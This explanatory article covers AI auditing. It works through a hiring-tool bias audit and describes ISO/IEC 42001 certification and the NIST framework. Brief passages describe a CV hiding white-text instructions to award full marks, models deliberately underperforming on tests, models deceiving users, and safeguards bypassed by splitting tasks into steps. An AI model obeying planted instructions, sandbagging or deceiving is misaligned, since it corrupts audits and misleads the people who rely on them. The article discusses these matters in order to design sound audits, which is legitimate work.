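# Human Auditors of AI Systems and the State of National AI Auditing Standards

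## What is an AI audit, and what standards does it depend on?

An AI audit is an independent check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The auditor bases the findings on evidence and sets them out in a report. The idea comes from accounting, where an outside accountant examines a company's books and gives an opinion that investors and lenders can use without seeing the books. An AI auditor might examine a program that ranks job applicants, a chatbot for children, or the safety procedures of a company that trains large general-purpose models.

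*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found, however, that people often use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation", "impact assessment" and "assurance" interchangeably, and that this confusion leads them to expect more from an exercise than it can deliver.

### The parts of an audit

A hypothetical retailer buys software that scores job applications from 0 to 100. Its recruiters read only applications that score 70 or more, and someone suspects that the software gives women unfairly low scores.

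An audit of this tool needs an auditee, the organisation whose system or practices the auditor examines. That could be the vendor or the retailer, and the choice matters because the vendor knows how it built the software, but only the retailer knows that it set the passing score at 70. The audit also needs an auditor with no stake in the result, and criteria, the requirements the auditor checks the tool against. Suppose the criterion is that every group's pass rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's pass rate, a rule of thumb that American employment regulators have long used.

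The auditor then gathers evidence. The records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women show that 300 men and 210 women passed. The pass rates are 30% for men and 21% for women, and 21 divided by 30 is 0.70. Because 0.70 is less than 0.80, the auditor's finding is that the tool does not meet the criterion on this point. There may be other findings, such as on disability or record-keeping, and the auditor weighs them all before reaching a conclusion. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the general auditing guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has the same sequence of evidence, finding and conclusion.

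The remaining part is a reader who relies on the report. ISO's definition of an audit doesn't mention this reader, but accountants treat the reader as central. Under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of an international standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts, the conclusion is meant to raise the confidence of "intended users other than the responsible party". For the hiring tool, those users might be applicants or a regulator, neither of whom can inspect the software. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, lists five elements that every such engagement must have: a relationship between three parties (auditor, responsible organisation and users), a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report.

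Accountants also recognise two ways of splitting the work between vendor and auditor. In an attestation engagement, the vendor calculates and publishes the 0.70, and the auditor checks it. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. An attestation engagement therefore depends heavily on what the vendor chose to state.

### What separates an audit from its neighbours

The two pass rates alone are an evaluation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and the organisations that run them. It uses "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as a vendor's promise that its software never sees applicants' names. An audit may use both. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats the evaluation as the test that assessors run within the more formal process of an audit. The technique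 can therefore be the same in an evaluation and an audit, but an audit adds an independent person who compares the number with a criterion and is accountable for the result.

Any flaw in an evaluation score also becomes a flaw in the audit that relies on it. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

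Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation in which testers attack the system. A red team might hide white text in a CV instructing the software to award full marks. Bogen points out that such exercises can have different aims. A team looking for unforeseen harms should be broad and free to explore, but specialists with a fixed protocol may be better at testing a particular safeguard. Failed attacks do not establish that the software treats men and women alike.

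After an audit, a certifying body reviews the auditor's findings and decides whether to issue a certificate. The certificate's value depends on the criteria behind it. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, covers a vendor's policies and processes for controlling AI. The vendor could be certified under it and still sell software that passes 21 women for every 30 men.

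A regulator's inspection can look just like an audit to the organization being inspected, and ISO counts audits by regulatory authorities as third-party audits. But an inspector acts under a statute and may be able to demand records or impose a fine, whereas a private auditor works under a contract and can usually only report findings.

In an internal review, the vendor's or retailer's own staff check the tool. This can catch problems early, when they are easy to fix. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) says outsiders find internal reviews less credible, partly because organisations do them differently and seldom share the results.

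Work done by an outsider is not necessarily an audit. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for developers of the most capable models, describes some third-party work as "supplementation", in which the outsider mainly provides expertise or extra staff during a busy period of testing rather than checking the developer's claims. This is closer to consulting, which the accountants' standard expressly excludes from assurance.

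Some researchers define these terms differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for the combination of technology and process checks, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Much published work called auditing would also not count as an audit in an older field. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on auditing how the parts of an AI system work together. They found large gaps between this work and what a traditional audit requires, such as independent outside auditors and a process that follows a standard. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. The searches ended in November 2024 and covered one narrow area of research, so the findings are a poor guide to what commercial auditors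 do today, but they suggest that researchers had settled little by then.

### Who audits, and with how much confidence

Auditors classify audits by the auditor's relation to the auditee. If the vendor's own quality team audits the hiring software, that is a first-party audit. Under ISO's definition, it is still a first-party audit when the vendor pays a consultant to do it on its behalf. If the retailer audits the vendor as a customer with an interest in the product, that is a second-party audit. A third-party audit is done by a body that did not build the system and does not sell or use it.

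Auditors can therefore be independent to different degrees. For internal audits, ISO asks only that auditors be independent of the function being audited where practicable, so the team that wrote the scoring code should not also check it. Bogen reserves the highest grade of independence for people who face no constraints on what they investigate or how they describe their findings, so even a third-party auditor falls short if its contract lets the vendor choose the questions.

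A reader also needs to know how hard the auditor looked. Accountants offer two levels of assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the tool met the criterion." In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words the conclusion negatively, such as "nothing came to our attention to make us believe that the tool failed the criterion." The two conclusions sound alike to a layman, but the second gives much less assurance.

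For example, suppose the retailer promises to tell every rejected applicant that software scored them, but breaks that promise in 5% of cases. An auditor who checks 20 rejections at random has a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of seeing no breach. With 90 rejections, the chance drops to about 1%. The two levels differ in more than sample size, but an auditor with either sample size who saw no breach could truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention.

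Neither level is a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in finance, in which the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance and have a weak record of catching deliberate deception. For the most advanced AI developers, they propose four ascending levels, the top two of which are meant to deal with an auditee that lies.

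### Three kinds of standard

The auditor needs criteria, such as the 80% rule, to judge whether the ratio of 0.70 is good or bad.

Two honest auditors can still apply the rule and get different ratios. One might use a full year of applications and the other only those for seasonal jobs in December. One might drop applicants who left the gender box blank, while the other guesses their gender from their first names. An audit method standard deals with this by specifying how auditors plan the work, gather and sample evidence, document it and report. ISO says its auditing principles aim to let auditors who work separately "reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances".

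Auditor requirements are rules on auditors' competence, independence, quality control and discipline. For example, they would determine whether a firm that helped the vendor design the scoring may later audit it, and who can bar the firm from auditing if it does so against the rules.

| Kind of standard | What it settles | In a financial audit | For the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | What counts as acceptable | Accounting rules | The 80% ratio |
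| Audit method standard | How to gather, weigh and report evidence | Auditing standards | Which applications to sample, and how to treat missing data |
| Auditor requirements | Who may audit, and who disciplines them | Licences, ethics codes, inspections of audit firms | Training, limits on prior consulting, a way to remove bad auditors |

Financial auditing has all three layers. Say a company signs a three-year contract in December for $3 million. Accounting rules determine how much of that it may count as this year's revenue. Auditing standards determine what the auditor must do to be satisfied that the contract is real, which might include writing to the customer. Licensing rules determine who may sign the opinion. The layers depend on one another. ICAEW, for example, places the standards on quality management and the accountants' code of ethics above the framework for assurance work,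 so that they apply to all of it. The IAASB (2021), the board that writes international auditing standards, explains that an audit serves its purpose only if users are confident that the auditor worked to a suitable standard.

In the United States, much of this system was created after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning about as much from consulting for the company ($27 million) as from auditing it ($25 million), and had been in a position to audit work it had helped to design. Accounting rules and auditing standards already existed, but the auditor's independence had failed. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board writes standards for audits of public companies, registers and inspects the firms that do them, and punishes misconduct. Even so, as Brundage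 and colleagues note, its inspectors have repeatedly complained of box-ticking, and there was later another auditing scandal at the German payments company Wirecard. The full set of standards makes bad audits easier to recognise and punish, but does not prevent all of them.

Of the three kinds of standards, AI has a fair number of criteria but far fewer agreed methods or rules for auditors. Trade groups opposing a California bill on AI auditors went further, calling the whole field "virtually non-existent" because it lacks standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and resources. Their letter appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

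### From outside investigations to audit laws

People were auditing algorithms long before most of today's AI companies existed. American Airlines began using a computer program for bookings in the 1960s and later extended it to other airlines. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an audit in the 1980s found that the program put American's own flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that the favourable display was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system". Regulators eventually wrote rules against the practice.

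The best-known modern case is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, compared its scores with what defendants went on to do. They found that black defendants were 77% more likely than white ones to get a higher risk score for violent crime, after adjusting for prior crimes, age, gender and actual reoffending. Verma and colleagues call this an audit. It was independent and based on evidence, but it had no agreed criterion. The software's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Statisticians soon showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot be fair in that sense and also have equal error rates for each group. No law or standard specified which kind of fairness COMPAS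 had to meet, so there was no agreed way to settle the dispute.

Outsiders repeatedly found problems in AI systems. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo-cropping favoured white faces over black ones and women over men, and the company later confirmed it. But outside investigators choose their own targets, work with whatever they can obtain from outside, and cannot make anyone respond.

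Legislators have since tried to make the check routine. New York City began enforcing yearly bias audits of hiring tools in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for outside bodies to assess some high-risk systems. Illinois has enacted a law requiring yearly audits of the largest frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic, one of these companies, argued in 2024 for third-party testing that industry, government and academics would develop through trial and error. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing and auditing like that for aircraft.

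Standards for AI audits have not kept pace with demand. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described AI assurance as already under way but fragmented and largely ad hoc. By July 2026, California legislators had included independent audit requirements in at least six AI bills, but none of those requirements had become law. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a robust framework for deciding who may audit, what standards auditors must apply, and how to keep them independent, competent and accountable.

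## What does an AI auditor check, and how?

An auditor working today has to start before legislators settle those rules, and must first decide what to examine. Two firms could both truthfully say they had audited a retailer's hiring software if one had tested its scores and the other had read the vendor's policies. A reader would learn quite different things from their reports.

### The objects of an audit

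Most people probably picture an audit of the system's behaviour. For hiring software, the auditor feeds in known inputs, such as job applications, and examines the outputs. The software would fail on accuracy if it gave high scores to people who then did the job badly, and on bias if it passed far fewer women than equally qualified men. It would lack robustness if a score changed when an applicant saved the same CV in another format. A security failure might let an outsider read other people's applications.

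Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, by authors from the accounting firm KPMG, describes a fictional lending app. When the app refuses a loan, it shows the customer what would have changed the decision, such as an income €500 a month higher. An auditor can check this by resubmitting the application with the extra €500. If the app still refuses the loan, the explanation was wrong.

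When auditing data and documentation, an auditor checks where the training examples came from, who labelled them, and which version of the software was running on a given day. The auditor might discover that the vendor trained the model on ten years of hires who were nearly all men, or that nobody can tell which version rejected an applicant in March. Verma and colleagues say that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, which leaves auditors unable to validate the data properly. They also distinguish auditable systems from explainable ones. An auditor can examine a large neural network if the vendor has kept the data, logs and old versions, even if nobody can explain why it gave a CV 64 points instead of 71.

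Internal controls are the procedures an organisation uses to prevent or catch mistakes. The retailer might require someone to compare men's and women's pass rates every month and suspend the software if the ratio drops below 0.80. The auditor checks whether the rule is sensible and whether staff follow it, using dated records and evidence of what people did after a warning. It would be a failure if records were missing for four months of the year, or if complete records showed that the ratio fell to 0.70 in May and nobody acted.

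An auditor assessing legal compliance checks a system against the statute's requirements, which may have little to do with how well the software works. The European Union's AI Act requires logs and technical documentation for high-risk systems, so a fair and accurate hiring tool without logs would still fail.

Auditors also check whether a developer's safety claims are true. If a company says it tested its newest model for help with biological weapons before release, the auditor would want the test records, their dates, the exact version tested, and the notes of the meeting that approved the release. These could show that the claim is false, or that it is true but misleading because the company tested an earlier version. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine computing hardware, since a developer's records of computer use could reveal a large training run that it had not disclosed,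 though they admit that such accounting is technically hard. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four assurance levels.

Checking a company's claims is not enough, because a company that promises very little can easily be truthful. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to compare the company's practices with outside standards as well. When they surveyed the field in December 2025, third-party assessments of frontier developers still focused much more on the models than on how the companies were run.

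### From acceptance to test results

Suppose the retailer uses its software to screen applicants for a new warehouse. Over six months 200 men and 150 women apply, and the retailer hires an outside firm to audit the screening. According to Compact, the audit follows much the same order as any other audit of an IT system.

Before signing a contract, the firm decides whether it should take the job. It checks that nobody on the team owns shares in the retailer or the vendor or helped to design the scoring, and that its fee doesn't depend on the result. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that a firm specialising in frontier developers might struggle to stay below such a limit because there are so few of these developers. The firm also checks whether it has the right skills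 and whether the evidence exists. If the retailer never recorded applicants' sex, for example, the firm may have to narrow the job or decline it.

The contract should next define the audit's scope by specifying the software version, the jobs, the period, and whether the audit covers the recruiters' decisions as well as the scores. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware calls part of this process "scope negotiation", in which the vendor first considers which risks it is trying to reduce, and this later helps determine the criteria. This is sensible up to a point because the vendor knows its product best, but the vendor could also leave out awkward questions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope in response to what they find during the audit.

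The auditor then chooses the criteria. Compact says these should vary with the system and its purpose. Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY makes a similar point in the *Journal of Accountancy*, contrasting software that books a holiday with software that performs heart surgery. Tailoring the criteria may mean that two audits are no longer comparable, so Compact recommends starting from recognised frameworks and explaining any choices. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors register their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, as scientists often do with experiments.

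The auditor uses a risk assessment to decide where to spend the most time. For example, the software might penalise gaps in employment, which could affect women more than men. The vendor might have updated the model halfway through the six months, or a recruiter might have lowered the pass mark during a busy week. The auditor can't investigate every possibility, so the report should list those left out.

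Document review and interviews work best together. The auditor reads the version history, the retailer's fairness policy and any complaints, then asks a recruiter and an engineer separately who can change the pass mark of 70. If both say that only the head of recruitment can, but the access log shows changes from five other accounts, the auditor has found a problem that the policy or the interviews alone would not have revealed. The auditor can also use interviews to judge how far to trust the documents, for instance by asking who wrote them and under what pressure.

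Finally, the auditor tests the software. In "reperformance", the auditor runs the same 350 applications through the same version with the same settings to check whether the scores match. With a conventional scoring model, they should match exactly. A large language model may give different answers to the same input, so the auditor would need to decide beforehand how much variation is acceptable and run each application several times. The auditor can also write new applications, such as pairs of CVs that differ only in the first name, or build its own simple model for comparison.

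None of this helps if the auditor tests a different version from the one real applicants face. Tests of the most capable models can also go wrong if the developer has trained the model on the test questions, or if the model deliberately underperforms. Brundage and colleagues suggest hiding marked data in tests so that auditors can later detect whether a developer has trained a model on those tests.

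### Does a ratio of 0.75 pass?

The software selected 80 of the 200 men and 45 of the 150 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.75.

The 80% rule comes from an American guideline called the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. The software narrowly fails this test. If it had selected 48 women instead of 45, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

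But 350 applicants is not a huge number, and some gap could arise by chance even if the software treated men and women alike. A significance test asks how often chance would produce a gap at least this large. Overall, the software selected 125 of 350 applicants, or 35.7%. If both groups really had that same rate, the typical size of a chance gap (the standard error) would be

√(0.357 × 0.643 × (1/200 + 1/150)) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points.

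Dividing the observed gap of 10 points by 5.2 gives a z-score of about 1.93, just below the usual threshold of 1.96 for significance at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 5.3% of the time.

Many textbooks give a second version of this test, which calculates the standard error from the two groups' separate rates instead of the combined rate. Here that version gives a z-score of 1.961, just over the threshold.

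| Criterion the auditor fixed beforehand | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Women's rate is at least 80% of men's | 0.75 | Not met |
| No significant gap at the 5% level, using the combined rate | z ≈ 1.93 | Met |
| No significant gap at the 5% level, using separate rates | z ≈ 1.961 | Not met |
| The tool fails only if the ratio is below 0.80 and the gap is significant, using the combined rate | 0.75 and z ≈ 1.93 | Met |

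Every row uses the same data. An auditor who saw the results first could pick the verdict the client wanted and defend it with a respectable method. That is the best argument for fixing the criterion in advance, including the formula, the period and the treatment of missing data.

The ratio measures how large the gap is, and the z-score measures how hard the gap would be to explain by chance. With twice as many applicants and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.75 but the z-score would rise to 2.73. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women and selection rates of 40% and 38%, the ratio would be 0.95 but the z-score would be 2.90. A small employer can therefore pass a significance test with a larger gap than one that would make a large employer fail.

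A "not significant" result also doesn't mean that the software is fair. A standard 95% confidence interval for the warehouse runs from almost no gap to a gap of 20 percentage points. The sensible next step is to collect more data, if the audit's timetable allows.

The federal text allows for both ideas. A gap bigger than the rule allows may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller gap may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. Whether 350 applicants is a small number is a matter of judgement. American courts have used both the ratio and significance tests, which often give opposite results. New York City's compulsory bias audits must include the ratio, but the city sets no pass mark.

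An employer can fail the four-fifths rule without breaking the law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a person who claims disparate impact (a practice that falls more heavily on one group, whatever the employer intended) must first show that a particular practice caused the gap. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. An audit of legal compliance would therefore need evidence about the warehouse job, such as whether people with higher scores do it better. *Title VII and AI* (2023), guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), discussed how these requirements might apply to AI hiring tools.

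The American criterion is in dispute. A June 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The opinion would let an employer defend a practice by showing only that it rationally serves a valid business purpose. In contrast, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal test for any screening tool should remain whether it measures what the job requires, and that without such protection AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons nobody can explain.

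The EEOC now plans to withdraw the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Withdrawal would not change Title VII, and private claimants and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims. An auditor can keep using 0.80 as a criterion, but should state in the report where the number comes from and whether the guideline was in force during the period the report covers.

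### From finding to follow-up

Suppose the auditor had set the four-fifths rule as the criterion. The draft finding would include the rule, the two rates, the ratio of 0.75 and, ideally, the likely cause. The retailer would then get a chance to respond.

This step can change the result. Suppose the retailer says that ten of the women's rejected applications were duplicates. Without them, the software selected 45 of 140 women, the ratio rises to 0.804, and the tool passes. The auditor should check the claim and also look for duplicates among the men, which the retailer had no reason to mention. If ten of the men's rejected applications were duplicates too, the ratio falls to 0.76. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct errors and add context at set points in the audit. They also want the companies' objections recorded so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with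 them.

The retailer or vendor might also refuse to hand something over, such as the version history. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses without good reason. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence qualify their opinion or decline to give one, so an AI auditor should at least report a refusal in the conclusion.

The final report sets out the scope, anything the auditor excluded and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. Illinois prescribes the contents by law for its audits of frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and giving the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. They also cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when the lead auditor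 has to sign the findings. The report should cover a stated period and make no promises about the future because, as Compact says, even stress tests cannot guarantee how a system will behave later.

In the follow-up, the auditor checks whether the retailer has fixed the problem. A fix can itself be discriminatory. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact, so discarding them was discrimination. A retailer that gave every woman extra points to bring the ratio up to 0.80 would risk similar liability. It would do better to identify which part of the scoring causes the gap and check whether the job requires what that part measures.

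Someone also has to decide when the audit expires. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. They suggest monitoring things that change quickly, such as software settings, continuously. A certificate would lapse when the system changed significantly, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on how big the change must be.

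### Controls and outcomes

Suppose the auditor had looked only at the retailer's controls. Staff compared men's and women's selection rates every month, as the policy required, and a manager signed each record. The auditor would have found all the records in order and reported no problems.

The policy, however, combines every job in the company. Besides the warehouse applicants, 1,000 men and 1,050 women applied for shop jobs during the same six months, and the software selected 40% of each group. Across the whole company it selected 480 of 1,200 men and 465 of 1,200 women, a ratio of 0.97. The control worked as the retailer designed it but did not detect the disparity in the warehouse. An audit of controls can show that people followed a procedure, but the procedure may measure the wrong thing or omit a danger that nobody thought of.

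The reverse mistake is to test the software, get a good result and conclude that the organisation has it under control. The warehouse ratio might be 0.95 in October because the vendor happened to supply a good version. If nobody at the retailer checks updates, a worse version could arrive in November and run for a year. The October result would still be correct for the version tested. To learn whether the controls work, the auditor has to look for past faults and see whether anybody caught them, or introduce a harmless fault and see whether anybody notices.

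Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an "abstraction error," in which the auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the whole. They describe several forms it can take at a frontier developer. An auditor might test the well-behaved public chatbot and never see an internal version with fewer restrictions. A model might refuse harmful requests in a chat window but help with them when a larger program breaks the task into steps. The public product might also be well protected while thieves can reach the files that contain the model and run it without the safeguards.

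Compact pairs the two kinds of work. For fairness, its auditor reviews the lender's policies on bias and compares approval rates between groups. For reliability, the auditor reads the monitoring logs and re-runs old applications. This is a reasonable minimum, but some of the suggested tests are weak. For security, Compact proposes inspecting about five to ten instances of data handling to see whether the lender encrypted the data properly. If the lender failed to do so one time in twenty, an auditor who checked ten instances would have a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong.

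They also say that reports should separate procedures that support reasonable assurance, such as testing outputs, from those that support only limited assurance, such as reviewing controls. That division seems too simple, because accountants regularly give reasonable assurance about controls, for instance in the SOC 2 reports that many software companies obtain on their security. Telling the reader whether the assurance is about the procedures or the results is more important.

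A bad test result can mislead in the same way. Brundage and colleagues note that a model with worrying tendencies, such as deceiving its users, may still pose little risk if the systems around it are strong enough. An auditor relying on that argument would have to test those systems too, preferably by having someone try hard to get past them.

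## Which published standards can AI be audited against?

Most published standards for AI apply to an organisation's procedures, and few set results that the AI itself must achieve. An auditor examining how the vendor of the hiring software manages risk can choose among several documents. The two best known, ISO/IEC 42001 and the American government's AI Risk Management Framework, set no minimum figure, such as 0.80, for the software to meet.

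Both of those supply criteria. So do the Trust Services Criteria, which accountants use for SOC 2 reports on companies' data controls, and AIUC-1, a newer private standard for AI agents (programs that take actions, such as issuing refunds). Auditors mostly take their methods from rules that apply to any subject, such as ISO's auditing guidelines and the accountants' attestation standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 set requirements for the bodies that issue ISO certificates, while accountants have their own licensing and ethics rules. European standards bodies are writing separate criteria for the EU's AI Act.

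The wording of a standard affects what an auditor can conclude about a vendor. *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, explains that requirements use "shall" and guidelines use "should" or "may". An auditor can find that a vendor violated a "shall" requirement, but if the vendor didn't follow a "should" guideline, the auditor can only report that it chose to do something else.

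Many of these documents also cost money. NTIA calculated that buying the standards people had cited to it from ISO and IEEE, an engineers' association, would cost more than $1,700. A rejected job applicant who wanted to know what the vendor's certificate meant would probably have to buy the standard.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard for AI, as ISO 9001 is for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 is for information security. A company that adopts it must write an AI policy, decide who is responsible for what, and assess both the risks of its AI and the possible effects on people. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and fix any problems. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and event logs. The company must record which controls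 it uses and justify any it leaves out.

The company also decides how much risk it will accept. Suppose the vendor's policy accepts any ratio above 0.65. The vendor measures 0.70 and records the result, and a manager signs the record. An auditor could ask why the vendor chose 0.65 and whether it had considered employment law, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify a ratio to use instead.

### How a company earns the certificate

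The company first decides which parts of its business the management system will cover, then hires a certifying body. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit.

In stage 1, the auditor reads the documents and checks the design of the management system. The auditor might notice that the vendor's risk assessment omits disabled applicants, and the vendor could fix this before stage 2.

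In stage 2, the auditor checks whether staff do what the documents require. If the policy calls for a bias test before every release, the auditor might pick five releases and ask to see the five tests. One missing test would probably be a minor nonconformity, and the vendor could still get its certificate if it had an acceptable plan to fix it. If nobody had ever run a bias test, that would be a major nonconformity, which the vendor would have to correct before getting the certificate. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the person who decides whether to issue the certificate must not have taken part in the audit.

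The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. Surveillance audits can be narrower than the original audit, so an auditor might look at complaints and recent changes but leave data quality for the next visit. Before the three years are up, the company needs a recertification audit, which covers the whole management system again. A vendor certified in April 2026 would have surveillance audits by about April 2027 and April 2028, and need to complete recertification by April 2029.

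### What the certificate shows about a particular model

A certificate covers only the activities, products and sites listed in its scope statement. If the vendor's scope is "development of CV-ranking software at the Manchester office", the certificate doesn't cover the interview chatbot that its Dublin office makes, or the retailer's use of the CV software, including the decision to set the passing score at 70. If the vendor built its software on another company's language model, the auditor would have looked at how the vendor manages that supplier, not at how the supplier trained the model.

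For a model within its scope, the certificate shows that the developer had procedures for managing the risks of such models and that an outside auditor sampled records and found staff following those procedures. It also shows that no major nonconformity was unresolved when the certifying body granted the certificate.

A certificate doesn't show that the auditor looked at a particular model. If the vendor had 40 models in scope and the auditor chose five at random, each model had only a one in eight chance of being chosen. The certificate also doesn't show that the model is accurate, fair or safe, since the auditor need not have tested it, or that the current version existed at the auditor's last visit. Anthropic received a certificate in January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, but this was a finding about how the company manages AI, not about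 any of its Claude models.

The same handbook also lists IBM (for its Granite models), the software company UiPath and Changi Airport as holders. ISO's yearly survey is the usual source for the total number of certificates, but GlobalSTD's summary of the results, *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), has no figure for ISO/IEC 42001. It covers 16 standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, with 96,709 certificates, and ISO 9001, with 1,474,118.

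The ISO 9001 total rose 76% in one year, from 837,978. Because the standard dates from 1987, the rise probably has more to do with who reported their certificates than with how many companies earned one. The totals also don't measure the quality of the audits, which depends on the certifying bodies.

### Rules for the certifying bodies

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify any kind of management system. It requires them to be competent and impartial, and forbids them from consulting on management systems. It also sets out the stages of an audit, so it is partly a standard for audit methods.

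ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body, stresses that it supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 and does not replace it. A certifying body therefore has to meet both. The additions deal with the specialised knowledge that auditors need in areas such as data quality and transparency. (Credentials for individual auditors are a separate matter.)

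BSI (2025), the British standards body, presented ISO/IEC 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It said that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance, that AI developers provided many of these services, and that qualified auditors were scarce. BSI has a commercial interest because it sells both the standard and the certification, but its worry about developers assessing AI is reasonable.

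National accreditation bodies check the certifying bodies. BSI, for example, has accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from ANAB in the United States, RvA in the Netherlands and UKAS in Britain. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 as the criteria for these checks (ISO/IEC, 2025).

AI Governance Handbook argues that certification became credible only once ISO/IEC 42006 was in place, about six months after Anthropic got its certificate. That seems a little harsh, since ISO/IEC 17021-1 already applied to the accredited bodies that issued earlier certificates. ISO/IEC 42006 cannot supply the pass marks that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. Even a very competent auditor would have to accept the vendor's pass mark of 0.65 if the vendor had followed the required steps in choosing it.

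Certifying the product itself would require a different kind of scheme. EVS says that certifying bodies can combine ISO/IEC 42006 with schemes under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products and services. Somebody would still have to write the criteria for assessing the product.

### Why the NIST framework is hard to audit against

The other well-known set of criteria is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American federal agency. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers what the AI is for and whom it could affect, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the results. The four functions contain 72 more specific outcomes.

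One of the outcomes is that the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. The retailer in the warehouse example, which measured a ratio of 0.75, would achieve this outcome if it documented the result properly, and so would a retailer that measured 0.40. An auditor could criticise a badly designed evaluation, but the framework sets no ratio at which the software fails.

NIST deliberately set no thresholds for acceptable risk, because the acceptable amount depends on the use and on the law. NTIA accepts that standards without thresholds are less likely to go out of date, but warns that the public cannot assume a company that follows them has reduced its risks to an acceptable level. Standards bodies are also reluctant to settle political questions. For example, the Center for Democracy & Technology told NTIA that a standard for auditing bias might have to specify how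 much difference in performance between races or sexes is permissible.

The framework is also voluntary. A company can adopt some of its outcomes and skip others, so two companies that both claim to follow it may have done quite different things. NIST does not certify anyone against it.

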